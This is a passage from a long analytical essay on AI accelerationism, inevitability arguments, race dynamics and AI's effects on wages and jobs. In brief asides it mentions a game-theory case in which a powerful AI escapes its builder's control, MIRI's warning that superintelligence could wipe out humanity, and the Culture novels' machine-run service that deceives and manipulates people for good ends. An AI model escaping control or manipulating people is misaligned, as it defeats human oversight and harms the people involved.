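A follower of Hayek would answer that the boards would be worst at guessing which untried technology will work, because that is where knowledge is scarcest. Private investors can back a hundred unusual ideas and profit if one succeeds, but elected representatives who did the same would have to defend 99 failures in public. The plan would probably work better for decisions about hospitals and power grids, where the options are fairly well known, than for finding new inventions.

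### Morozov's objection

Morozov thinks Benanav still treats technology as a neutral instrument. As he reads Benanav's plan, people form their values in politics and civic life, the boards turn these values into criteria, and firms build machines to match. AI disrupts this sequence because using it changes what people value. A school board might decide that AI must not help pupils cheat, but after two years with chatbots the pupils and teachers may no longer agree on what counts as cheating. Nobody voted for that change, which came from product teams' decisions, terms of service and the habits of millions of users.

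He imagines an Investment Board that requires AI to be fair, private and sparing with energy, and suspects that people would still feel somebody had designed the AI "over our heads". He would rather see many cities, cooperatives and movements build AI systems, live with them, and change or abandon them. For example, a city might train an open model on public documents, while artists and archivists might build one for endangered languages.

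In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, his reply in The Ideas Letter, Benanav denies that he thinks technology is neutral. He also denies that AI is special in changing what people care about, since having a child or moving abroad does so too, and people still have to decide whether to do it. The boards would choose between rival projects, and society would work out what it valued partly by seeing how those projects turned out.

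Benanav adds that Morozov's experiments need computing power, energy and skilled staff, and that somebody has to decide who gets them. A school could try existing AI tools without asking anyone. But if a new system for a whole district cost 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points the education board had to invest that year, other schools would have to go without something.

Benanav would put green energy ahead of generative AI, so he is not an accelerationist. Part of his reason is that AI agents "remain undelivered", which is no longer true, at least in software.

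Morozov replies in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that Benanav's original essays never explain how working with a technology would change the values the boards apply. He also finds the plan joyless, and suspects that most people would rather colonise Mars than hold meetings about which lights to turn off.

Benanav has the stronger argument about scarcity, since even Morozov wants his experiments to have real resources and never says who would hand them out. Morozov describes a real circle, in which a technology changes the people who judge it, but societies have coped with this before. Television changed people's tastes and morals, and governments still regulated it, revising the rules as opinion shifted. AI would be harder to regulate if it changed people's minds faster than any board could respond, or if its owners used it to influence public opinion about regulating it.

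Morozov also needs a standard for judging AI. He would ask whether it enlarges what people can do and be, and he evidently expects that value to persist as people use the technology.

### Do Land and e/acc think technology is neutral?

Land regards technology and capital as one process, so he thinks a new owner could not separate the machines from capitalism. He could accept Noble's history of firms choosing machines to depend less on workers, because that is what he says capital does. On this point he is closer to Morozov and Saito than to most people who want faster AI, though he celebrates the connection between technology and capital and they regret it.

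The founders of e/acc only partly share the view that technology is neutral. They argue from physics that it tends towards more intelligence and greater use of energy, which would mean it is not neutral. Their theory of safety is much closer to the neutrality thesis, since they think an AI system that would be dangerous in the hands of a single authority would be fairly safe among many competitors. Andreessen thinks technology tends towards the good unless someone interferes. The people who believe technology is strictly neutral are therefore mainly socialists such as North, and libertarians who would punish misuse without regulating the product.

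### What stays scarce when machines do the work

The other premise, that productive power brings freedom, assumes that people are unfree mostly because there isn't enough to go round. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels take this idea about as far as it can go. They describe a spacefaring civilisation with no money and no need to work, where superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds people live in.

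Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich, and the society without bosses in his novels has an obvious appeal to the left. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) documents his following among the super-rich. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have praised or recommended the books. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers them the best picture of life after human-level AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy".

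The Culture has plenty of land because its machines build new worlds. On Earth, cheap robots could build more and taller buildings, but they couldn't add another plot beside a particular beach. If two families want the same house there and both become twice as rich, the price rises and one of them still doesn't get it. For the same reason, some of a basic income would probably go to landlords. A post-work society might reduce demand for housing in cities, though, since many people live there only because of their jobs.

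Machines need materials as well. According to *The Fetishism of AI*, a Marxist essay in Janata Weekly, producing a tonne of lithium for batteries evaporates about two million litres of water. Better technology could reduce the resources needed, but in 2026 people also compete for computing power and the electricity to run it.

Status is harder to make abundant than land, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, the Culture novel that Zuckerberg chose for his book club, a famous games player has every material thing he could want but still cheats for the chance of a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has achieved. A rich society can ease the competition by having more kinds of success, so that someone who loses at chess can do well in a choir, but it can't give everyone first place in the contest they care about most.

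Political power is scarce in a similar way. When two groups want opposite decisions, more say for one means less for the other, however much food and housing there is. In the Culture, the Minds hold most of this power. They are usually kind, but their secret service, Special Circumstances, deceives and manipulates people for what it considers good ends. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels make government by superintelligence look normal, and that this helps technology executives justify doing harm now for the sake of a better future. Such an effect is hard to show, and they acknowledge that science fiction doesn't strictly determine what the industry does. Their reading of the politics is more convincing, because the Culture's citizens have nearly everything except control over the machines that provide it.

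Socialists and executives can both admire this future partly because the novels take place long after the Culture has settled who owns what. A socialist can assume that the public took over the machines, and an executive can assume that a company built them and they turned out well. Abundance would free people from a great deal of hardship and drudgery, but those living through the change would still have to decide who owns the machines.

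### Where the three cases part

The traditions disagree about who will bring about the change. Williams and Srnicek hoped for a new working-class movement. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) proposes a sequence of reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make the next one possible. Libertarians expect entrepreneurs and their customers to bring about most of it once government stops interfering, and techno-optimists put more trust in scientists and engineers. Land thinks capital is already causing the change and needs nobody's help.

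They also mean different things by freedom. *Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* (2026) uses the term "synthetic liberty" for the freedom people gain when shared infrastructure meets their basic needs. Many post-work socialists would recognise the idea. Libertarians consider a person free when nobody interferes with their choices, even if that person is poor. Techno-optimists care more about how much people are able to do, including how long they live.

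If a government taxed data centres to pay everyone a basic income, and a cleaner used hers to give up night work, a post-work socialist would say she had become freer. A libertarian would point out that the state had taken other people's money to pay her, and Andreessen would worry that the tax had delayed cures by slowing AI down.

They wouldn't even agree on whether the tax had accelerated anything. Andreessen would clearly see it as deceleration. Srnicek and Williams would hope that losing the cleaner pushed her employer to buy a machine, the kind of acceleration they wanted.

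## Is advanced AI inevitable?

The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They would probably say that a tax on data centres hardly matters in the long run, because someone will automate the economy whatever governments do. In their view, people can only choose whether to hurry full automation along or wait for others to do it.

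People on the left and the right make milder versions of this argument when somebody proposes slowing AI down. The argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately. For example, even if nobody can prevent advanced AI, governments might still be able to delay it by twenty years or influence what kind arrives first.

### Inventions that arrive in pairs

Inventions depend on earlier ones, so nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this order the "tech tree" and argue that people discover it rather than design it. Their first evidence is that separate inventors often find the same thing at nearly the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by running a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain and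 Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design the same day. AI seems to fit the pattern too, since Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

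These cases show that few inventors are indispensable. Americans would still have had telephones without Bell, for example. The cases are weaker evidence about what a whole society can choose, because the inventors in each pair read much the same science, could buy similar materials and hoped for similar rewards. Whittle and von Ohain also lived in countries that were rearming. If only one AI laboratory stops work, little will probably change, since its competitors have the same chips and research papers, but a limit on chips would affect all of them.

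Such a limit would get harder to keep over time. Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism before becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained why in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some of the ideas behind neural networks are old and had little effect until computing became cheap. Once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody is likely to make the breakthrough.

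The second kind of evidence comes from isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, rectangular street grids, dyed cotton, currency, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

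Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes that advanced AI is inevitable. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas' backs instead of having them pull carts. He also mentions Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and the state, which many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented.

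A determinist could answer that Mexico did eventually get wheeled transport. Drago calls this kind of reply unfalsifiable, because any technology that hasn't arrived could still arrive later. The reply also makes determinism compatible with very long delays. Wheeled transport reached Mexico about 5,000 years after it appeared in Eurasia, and conquerors brought it. If that still counts as developing "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", so would developing advanced AI after a thousand-year delay.

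### Technologies with no substitute

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test than nuclear power of whether countries can turn a technology down. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they argue that this was easy because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nothing else is nearly as powerful as nuclear weapons, they say, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which failed to stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

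Drago notices that the claim has narrowed. It was first that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously, and is now that only those offering a quick and overwhelming advantage are unstoppable. The narrower claim is more plausible, though the evidence for it is mixed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but dozens of others have the industry to make them and haven't, partly because a stronger ally protects them or because inspectors visit their reactors.

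AI is partly like encryption software and smuggled machine designs, which were easy to copy, and partly like enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Once a company has released a model's files, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. But training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town, which would be hard to hide from inspectors. Governments would therefore have a much better chance of preventing the next generation of models than of withdrawing models already released.

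### Cohen's Marxist version

Socialists have an older theory of this kind. The philosopher G. A. Cohen set it out in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), a defence of the ideas in Marx's 1859 preface. Levine and Wright, in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, credited him with going boldly against most Western Marxists, who had abandoned those ideas. Left Voice quotes the two theses at the centre of the theory:

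- The Development Thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history.
- The Primacy Thesis is that the level of this development explains the nature of a society's relations of production.

Cohen defended the Development Thesis by arguing that people live with scarcity, are clever enough to find better ways of producing things, and are rational enough to keep them. The Primacy Thesis is harder to defend, because economic systems also affect technology. Capitalism, for example, pushes companies to invent. Cohen accepted this and built it into the theory through what he called a functional explanation. He thought capitalism arose and lasted because it suited the further growth of the productive forces, much as birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

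The theory suggests that wage labour exists because production at a certain stage needs workers whom employers can hire and dismiss. If AI removes that need, something else should eventually replace wage labour. Barnett and colleagues come very close to the Primacy Thesis when they write that some social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages".

Cohen's theory differs in two important ways. He wrote that productive forces "tend to grow in power", which allows for long periods of stagnation, so the theory can't predict whether full automation will come in 2030 or 2130. It also includes explicit premises for why the result should be good. Joshua Cohen's review of the book lists two further theses, that humanity will eventually overcome material hardship and that social hardship will then end as well, because material hardship causes it. The scarcity of status and power is a reason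 to doubt the second.

Cohen's theory has trouble explaining how one economic system replaces another. A new system might benefit almost everyone, but the people who profit from the old one have the police and the army. *What is living and what is dead in the marxist theory* argues that attempts to repair the theory mostly fail, and that they become plausible only by turning it into a kind of class-struggle theory. Technology then doesn't determine the outcome, which depends heavily on who wins the struggle. *Marxism and the Dialectical Method* criticises Cohen for presenting Marxism as a form of technological determinism at all.

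According to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), Cohen saw the fall of the Soviet Union as a dramatic confirmation of his theory that a society's form depends on how developed its productive forces are. But if the Soviet Union had flourished, a defender of the theory could have said that its productive forces were developed enough. Unless someone specifies the necessary level of development in advance, Cohen's theory has the same weakness that Drago finds in Mechanize's.

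The dispute affects how much a socialist should want AI. A socialist who thinks socialism failed in Russia because the country was too poor has a reason to want far more productive technology before the next attempt, while one who thinks class struggle decides whether socialism succeeds has much less reason to wait for it.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Many people who reject grand theories of history still believe that a rival will build advanced AI if their own side doesn't. In January 2025 the White House made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that opponents of regulation have cited the supposed race with China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. It says companies now also cite the race when they ask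 for government help. OpenAI has argued that a broader right to train models on copyrighted work is a matter of national security.

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable may be true even if it is convenient for people who want to accelerate AI. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it. China's government is also openly pushing for the use of AI across its whole economy.

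But the race argument holds only if there is a rival and building AI is worthwhile whatever that rival does. Suppose two countries can each build a very powerful AI or hold back. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the first country.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 1 |
| We build | 4 | 2 |

Each country does one point better here by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking them. The countries would need an agreement with penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice.

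Now suppose the AI might also escape its builder's control, so that building alone is worth only 2.5. Each country then prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

3q + (1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q)

which means that q has to be more than two-thirds. The exact figures are only illustrative, but in this second case inspections could be enough, because they would let each side see that the other had stopped.

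People who think AI is fairly safe tend to see the first situation, while those who fear a catastrophe tend to see the second. The race argument therefore doesn't make the danger irrelevant, because its strength depends on how great the danger is. Telling everyone that the other side will never stop also lowers their estimate of q, which makes a race more likely.

Estimates of a rival's progress can be badly wrong. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and hinting that Germany might be working on one. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project. Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb, though the Americans could hardly have counted on that.

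### How competition makes technology look self-directing

Dafoe explains why a race can make technology seem to advance on its own. He began with a disagreement among scholars. Those who study a single invention closely see people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning designs, so they conclude that people are in charge. Others study centuries of technology and find steady trends, such as ever faster transport, that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both can be right about their own scale, because people's choices can explain how one invention developed without explaining the long-term trend.

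Dafoe explains the long trends as a kind of natural selection. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, its neighbours have to adopt it too or risk losing their customers, land or independence. Ways of life survive because they compete well, whether or not anybody preferred them. Dafoe agrees with an old saying that technology only opens a door, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

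Actual wars can be rare because people anticipate them. Governments imagine losing a war and change course beforehand, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find out whether it fails without crashing a plane.

This better explains what Land calls a runaway process, because it doesn't require capital to have aims of its own. It also implies that the pressure varies. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics. If a technology is unavoidable because of competition, an agreement that reduces competition makes it easier to avoid.

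Competition may also favour technologies that aren't good for the people involved. Dafoe mentions evidence that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell after the invention of farming and stayed lower until the Industrial Revolution, but farming still spread. This example should worry anyone who thinks competition makes full automation inevitable, because it shows that a technology can prevail for thousands of years while making most people worse off.

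### Two technologies that people held back

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s until 1868. Japanese armies had firearms at the start of this period, but in Dafoe's telling, the government gathered all the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had forgotten how. This account is oversimplified, since villagers kept many old matchlock guns to scare animals away from their crops. But for roughly 200 years, Japan did stay out of the competition to build better weapons.

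Several conditions made this possible. Gunsmiths were few enough for one government to control. The samurai, who were at the top of society, had reason to prefer a world in which swordsmanship counted. The shoguns had also ended a long series of civil wars, so no lord stood to gain an advantage by rearming. Finally, Japan is a group of islands, and Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that a country on the Asian steppe would have faced the threat of invasion much sooner.

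The policy ended because it covered only Japan. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Within 15 years the shoguns had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

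Dafoe takes this as evidence that Japan's choice lasted only as long as foreigners allowed it to. That is true, but it still lasted about eight generations, and most supporters of a pause on AI would be very happy with a pause a tenth as long.

Human cloning is a more recent case of restraint, and so far nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, which made it seem more likely that the technique would work in people.

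No world authority enforces the restraint on human cloning, and the United States doesn't even have a federal ban. The restraint has probably held because hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning. Early attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and some very sick children, so a doctor who tried it would risk disgrace and, in many countries, prison. Couples who can't conceive usually have other options. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but point out that any competitive advantage would take many decades to appear. A country that cloned its best physicists, for example, would have to wait for the clones to grow up. They conclude that one generation without cloning is weak evidence about technologies that bring immediate benefits.

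They are right that AI is a harder case. It already makes money, several countries are developing it, and the sea can't protect a country that gives it up. But AI shares a feature with each of these technologies that could make restraint easier. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as few people in Japan could make guns. And if AI's builders came to believe that the next system would probably harm them too, they would have a reason to hold back even without the threat of punishment, as most doctors do with cloning.

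Lasting restraint would still need the main rivals to agree and be able to check on each other. Srnicek therefore thinks bans are politically hopeless. He may well be right about politics in 2026, but politics changes much faster than the physical limits that Mechanize's founders have in mind.

### Choosing the order and the form

Even if people cannot prevent a technology, they may still be able to build its safeguards first, an approach called differential technological development. Drago writes, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," and sees no reason why tools for cyberattacks have to arrive before tools for defence.

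Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal, so an energy company that looked only at prices would have ignored them. Governments subsidised them anyway because burning coal was warming the planet. Manufacturers learned to make solar panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and renewables now compete with fossil fuels on cost. Drago thinks AI itself arrived early because of choices like these. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return, and Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable.

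Dafoe considers the idea very important but is less hopeful about carrying it out. He gives the seat belt as an ideal case, because someone could have invented it before the car. Usually, though, a person who wants to steer technology has to find two workable paths, at least one of which nobody is already pursuing, and predict where each will lead. Investors are always looking for workable paths, so an overlooked one is hard to find. Solar power was an easier case because people could already see that it worked and what was wrong with coal.

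Drago mostly wants AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues think AI that replaces workers will prevail. They compare a vacuum cleaner, which needs a person in every room, with a thousand robots that could clean a thousand rooms without anyone. Drago replied in 2025 that AI agents were still unreliable and that tools that assist workers were more useful. That was reasonable then, but agents have since become much more capable, so his plan now depends more on customers or governments being willing to pay for the kind of AI they prefer. Both sides have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since Barnett's company, Mechanize, sells automation and Drago's, Workshop Labs, is building AI that serves individual users.

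Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago asks, in effect, why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if full automation is coming anyway. He compares this to Marx, who called for a revolution that he considered certain. Working towards something inevitable isn't quite a contradiction, because people may still be able to make it happen sooner. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". But if recruiting engineers only changes when full automation arrives, Mechanize's founders have to show that sooner is better.

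### From "inevitable" to "as fast as you can"

In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean separates three claims that she thinks talk of inevitability usually merges: you can't stop AI, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build and spread it as fast as you can. She compares AI to death. Nobody can stop death, but people try to postpone it, and only a monster would conclude that there should be more of it as soon as possible.

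Barnett and colleagues support the third claim with the benefits they expect from full automation: great abundance, medical cures that would lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But they give these benefits only a short passage, weigh no risks against them, and spend most of the essay on the first claim. The first claim doesn't support the third, because if AI will arrive whatever anyone does, so will its eventual benefits. Hurrying only changes how soon people get them and how well prepared they are.

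The timing of an inevitable event can still matter enormously, as it does when a baby is born at 24 weeks rather than 40. Barnett clearly thinks timing matters for AI, since he counts the lives that would be lost to a ten-year delay. If ten years can matter that much for cures, they can matter as much for safety research or for deciding who controls the systems.

How advanced AI arrives can matter as much as when. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of technological determinism but still rejects Mechanize's conclusion. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Speeding up AI gives societies less time to plan for it. Keller also considers the deaths that a delay would cause, and so wants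 self-driving cars sooner. This seems the right way to argue about speed, because it compares what people would gain and lose.

Dean goes further and claims that believing advanced AI is inevitable helps make it happen. Technology companies need enormous investments to build it, and investors are more willing to fund something they regard as certain. She is surely right that confidence attracts money, but investors have also believed in plenty of technologies that failed, so belief can't be the whole explanation for AI's progress.

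Dean opposes the technology companies, and she thinks people on the left who accept inevitability are repeating the wishes of the powerful. This is a little unfair to someone like Srnicek, who accepts something like the first of her three claims without the third. She also says that technology has no logic apart from human relations of power. Dafoe could agree, since the pressure he describes comes from people competing with each other.

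### Forecasts as arguments about history

The assumptions behind a forecast matter if it can influence investors and governments. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely disputes about how history works. It divides the participants into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge was a strong transformationalist because he called the change inevitable in 1983, while Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely but not certain.

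Fisher and Severini say the camps differ on three questions that technical knowledge alone can't settle:

- Can something that isn't biological be intelligent, and how would anyone know?
- How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
- Will progress keep accelerating, stay steady or slow down?

The record of such predictions is discouraging for both sides. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based a similar argument on computer chips. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve but thinks a steeper curve always follows. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use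 and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

The two men could look at much the same data and disagree, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Fisher and Severini also discuss economists who have found that each new idea takes more research effort than the last. That might slow progress, unless AI can supply the extra effort.

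The study shows well how much judgement goes into long forecasts, but it makes the dispute sound less open to evidence than it is. It reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans. That claim is testable, and later evidence counts against it, because AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved. Whether AI is truly intelligent also matters less now, since an employer can decide whether to replace an accountant with software without knowing the answer. How far the present trend will continue is still a question about history.

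Fisher and Severini, like Dean, think the belief that advanced AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. They write that if human-level AI does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. This fits the game between two countries, where each builds if it is sure enough that the other will.

Some critics find determinism almost everywhere. Technology and Society accuses Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who is not an accelerationist, of describing AI as an outside force acting on Americans. The charge seems overstated, because although Sanders says everybody agrees that AI will transform the country, he also insists that people can prevent the worst results by changing the law.

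*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) makes a broader version of the charge. It compares one text from each of three camps. For people worried about existential risk, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines what future each text describes, whom it expects to win or lose, what role it gives to science, and how much people can do to change the outcome.

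Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all give deterministic accounts of AI's future. MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments can switch its development off. Andreessen sees free markets and technology as the only route to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities organise against it. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such accounts leave governments with too few options, and prefer policies that adjust to what AI turns out to do.

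The word "deterministic" is too broad here. A warning that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes is not deterministic, because it assumes that the driver can brake. MIRI's text is a warning of this kind, and DAIR explicitly defends the right to refuse to build something. Each of the three texts is closer to claiming that only its own remedy will work. That is a different fault from claiming that nothing will work, and it is much further from Mechanize's position.

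Three texts also can't show how common any belief is. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot and say they haven't traced how these ideas reach policymakers. They chose manifestos, which tend to leave out doubts because they are written to rally supporters. A different choice could easily have changed the result. If Crawford had represented the enthusiasts, for example, they would have looked much less sure that progress happens on its own. The study includes no socialist who wants more automation, so it can't show whether left and right accelerationists share a belief in inevitability. That would require comparing many texts from both sides and counting the writers who think AI can't be stopped separately from those who only think it shouldn't be.

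## What happens to displaced workers?

People disagree widely about what will happen to workers as AI becomes able to do more of the work they are paid for. Market optimists expect new jobs and higher wages. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". People who want full automation, from post-work socialists to the founders of Mechanize, expect human labour to lose most of its economic value. Aaron Benanav thinks both groups pay too much attention to machines, and blames weak demand for labour mainly on slow economic growth.

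### A company that becomes 25 per cent more productive

Suppose a company employs 100 people five days a week, and new software lets each of them do 25 per cent more in a day. The same output now takes 400 days of work a week instead of 500. The company can get that from 80 people working five days or 100 people working four. If all 100 keep working five days, the company produces 25 per cent more.

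| Result | Weekly wages | Who gets the gain | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people, five days | $80,000 | The owner saves $20,000, and 20 people lose their jobs | Orders are flat and staff are easy to replace |
| 100 people, four days, same weekly pay | $100,000 | The staff get a free day | A strong union or a law binds competitors too |
| 100 people, four days, same daily pay | $80,000 | The owner saves $20,000, and each worker loses $200 | Staff can prevent dismissals but not pay cuts |
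| 100 people, five days, 25 per cent more output | $100,000 | The owner, the customers or the staff, depending on prices and pay | Customers want more |

The owner can usually choose the first result without the staff's agreement. A four-day week at full pay raises the cost of a day's work from $200 to $250, which uses up the whole gain. The owner will therefore agree to it only if refusing would cost more, which could happen if the staff can shut the company down, or if they have rare skills and could easily leave. An agreement covering the whole industry is safer for the staff than one with a single company.

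A four-day week at the same daily pay is a much weaker bargain for the staff. The owner saves exactly as much as by dismissing 20 people, and everyone on the staff loses a fifth of their weekly pay to keep those colleagues employed. So workers can't judge a politician's promise of "shorter hours" until they know how it would affect their pay.

### Why optimists expect more jobs

Optimists think a company that can do the same work with 80 people instead of 100 will often choose to produce more. If wages are its only cost, it can cut prices by 20 per cent without losing money, and it will keep all 100 people busy if the lower price raises sales by 25 per cent. If wages are half its costs, it can cut prices by only 10 per cent but still needs sales to rise by 25 per cent. Automation is therefore more likely to save jobs where labour is a large part of the price and customers buy much more when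 the price falls.

Automation has increased employment in some industries and reduced it in others. In the nineteenth century, power looms eliminated nearly all the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet American mills employed more weavers for decades because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Farm employment fell because people who can afford enough food don't eat twice as much when the price halves. Most farm workers' descendants found jobs elsewhere, partly because cheaper food left families with more money to spend on other things.

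Radiology seems to be following the same pattern as weaving so far. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, notes that AI can already outperform doctors at some radiology tasks, yet radiologists are busier and better paid than ever.

These examples support the optimists as long as people remain better than machines at something customers will pay for. Displaced weavers and farm workers could move to offices because looms and tractors couldn't do office work. A general-purpose AI might learn the new job as soon as it learns the old one, in which case optimists would need a different argument.

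### Comparative advantage

They usually argue from comparative advantage, which explains why two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith 2024) makes the best-known case for applying it to AI.

An AI system might use an hour of computing to draft 10 contracts or write 20 letters, while a person might draft one contract or write 10 letters in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth. Together they produce the most if the person writes letters and the AI concentrates on contracts.

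How much the person earns depends on the price of computing. If an hour of it costs $600, a letter from the AI costs $30, and an employer would pay the person up to $300 an hour to write 10 letters. If computing falls to $2 an hour, the AI's letters cost 10 cents each, and the person's hour is worth at most $1. The general rule is

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of computing × (person's hourly output ÷ AI's hourly output)

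The person has the same comparative advantage in both cases, so comparative advantage alone can't guarantee a decent wage. It protects wages only while computing is scarce enough that AI is more valuable on other tasks, and every new data centre makes computing less scarce.

A wage of $1 an hour would be less alarming if everything else became as cheap as letters. But food and housing need land and energy, which data centres need too. Smith accepts that people would be in trouble if they had to outbid AI for such resources. Hiring someone also has costs besides the wage, such as supervision and correcting mistakes. If those cost an employer $5 an hour, nobody would hire the letter writer even for nothing. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that companies choose whatever combination of people and machines gives the most output per dollar, so workers need to contribute something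 AI can't.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares workers to horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars. Similarly, some people might always prefer human athletes or companions, but there might not be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one. When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had said only that plentiful, well-paid work was possible. That claim is much easier to defend, but it gives workers little to rely on.

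### If AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what might happen if computers could do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work as computing expands, though people may keep some of the rest. Wages converge to the cost of the computing that could do the same job, and workers' share of all income falls towards zero.

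In this model, the average wage ends up higher than before because total output grows so much. Workers' share of total income still falls toward zero because computer owners' income grows without limit. Many workers can lose even as the average wage rises, and someone whose main skill takes little computing power to copy might earn very little.

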